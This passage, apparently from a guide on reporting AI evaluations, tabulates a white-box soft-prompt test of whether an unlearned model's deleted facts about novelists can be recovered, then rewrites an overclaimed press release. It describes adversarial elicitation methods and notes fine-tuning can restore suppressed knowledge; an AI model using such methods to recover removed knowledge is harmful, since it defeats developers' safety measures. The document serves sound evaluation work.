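| Method | Type of search, prompt length, starting values, settings and number of runs | Ten vectors, shared by all questions; best of five runs, chosen on separate questions |
| Target | The exact text or scoring rule, and whether it contains the answer | "Sure, the answer is", without the answer |
| Budget | Updates or queries, replies per question, computing time and staff hours | 3,000 updates per run, one reply per question, 40 staff hours |
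| Controls | The same search where the result should be high and where it should be low | The model before unlearning, and one that never saw the facts |
| Result | Scores, sample size and uncertainty | 8% of 200 new questions after unlearning, 81% before, 7% for the model that never saw the facts |
| Attackers covered | What an attacker could do that the test did or didn't include | Short soft prompts, but no fine-tuning and no text searches |
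| Redactions | What the developer removed, and whether the conclusions depend on it | None |

The report should also include failed runs and abandoned settings, since a null result may come from a learning rate that never worked. The evaluator should decide in advance which score would count as a recovery. Brundage and colleagues add that findings should come with the conditions under which they remain valid, and should lapse when those conditions change. Here, the result would lapse if the developer trained the model further.

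### Rewriting an overclaimed result

A press release about this test might contain the following sentence:

> White-box testing confirmed that the model has forgotten the novelists and that no prompt can recover the facts.

"White-box testing" suggests that the evaluator tried everything that white-box access allows, but this evaluator tried only soft prompts. "No prompt" covers long texts and conversations that nobody tested. "Forgotten" is also too strong, because a failed search can't distinguish facts that are gone from facts that it couldn't reach. The evidence supports a longer statement:

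> We had full access to the weights, with all filters off. With ten-vector soft prompts, the unlearned model correctly answered 8% of 200 new questions about the novelists, compared with 81% before unlearning and 7% for a model that never saw the facts. We did not test fine-tuning, text searches or longer prompts.

Even this result does not rule out some surviving knowledge. The scores of 8% and 7% correspond to 16 and 14 correct answers. If the evaluator treats the two samples as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +6 percentage points. The test could therefore have missed surviving knowledge that let the model answer a few per cent of the questions. More questions would narrow the interval.

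The score of 81% before unlearning shows that the search can bring out the facts when nothing suppresses them, but not that it can overcome suppression, which is what the evaluator most needs to know. A short fine-tuning run on unrelated text would be a sensible next test, because such training restored some of the knowledge that unlearning had suppressed in the study by Che and colleagues.
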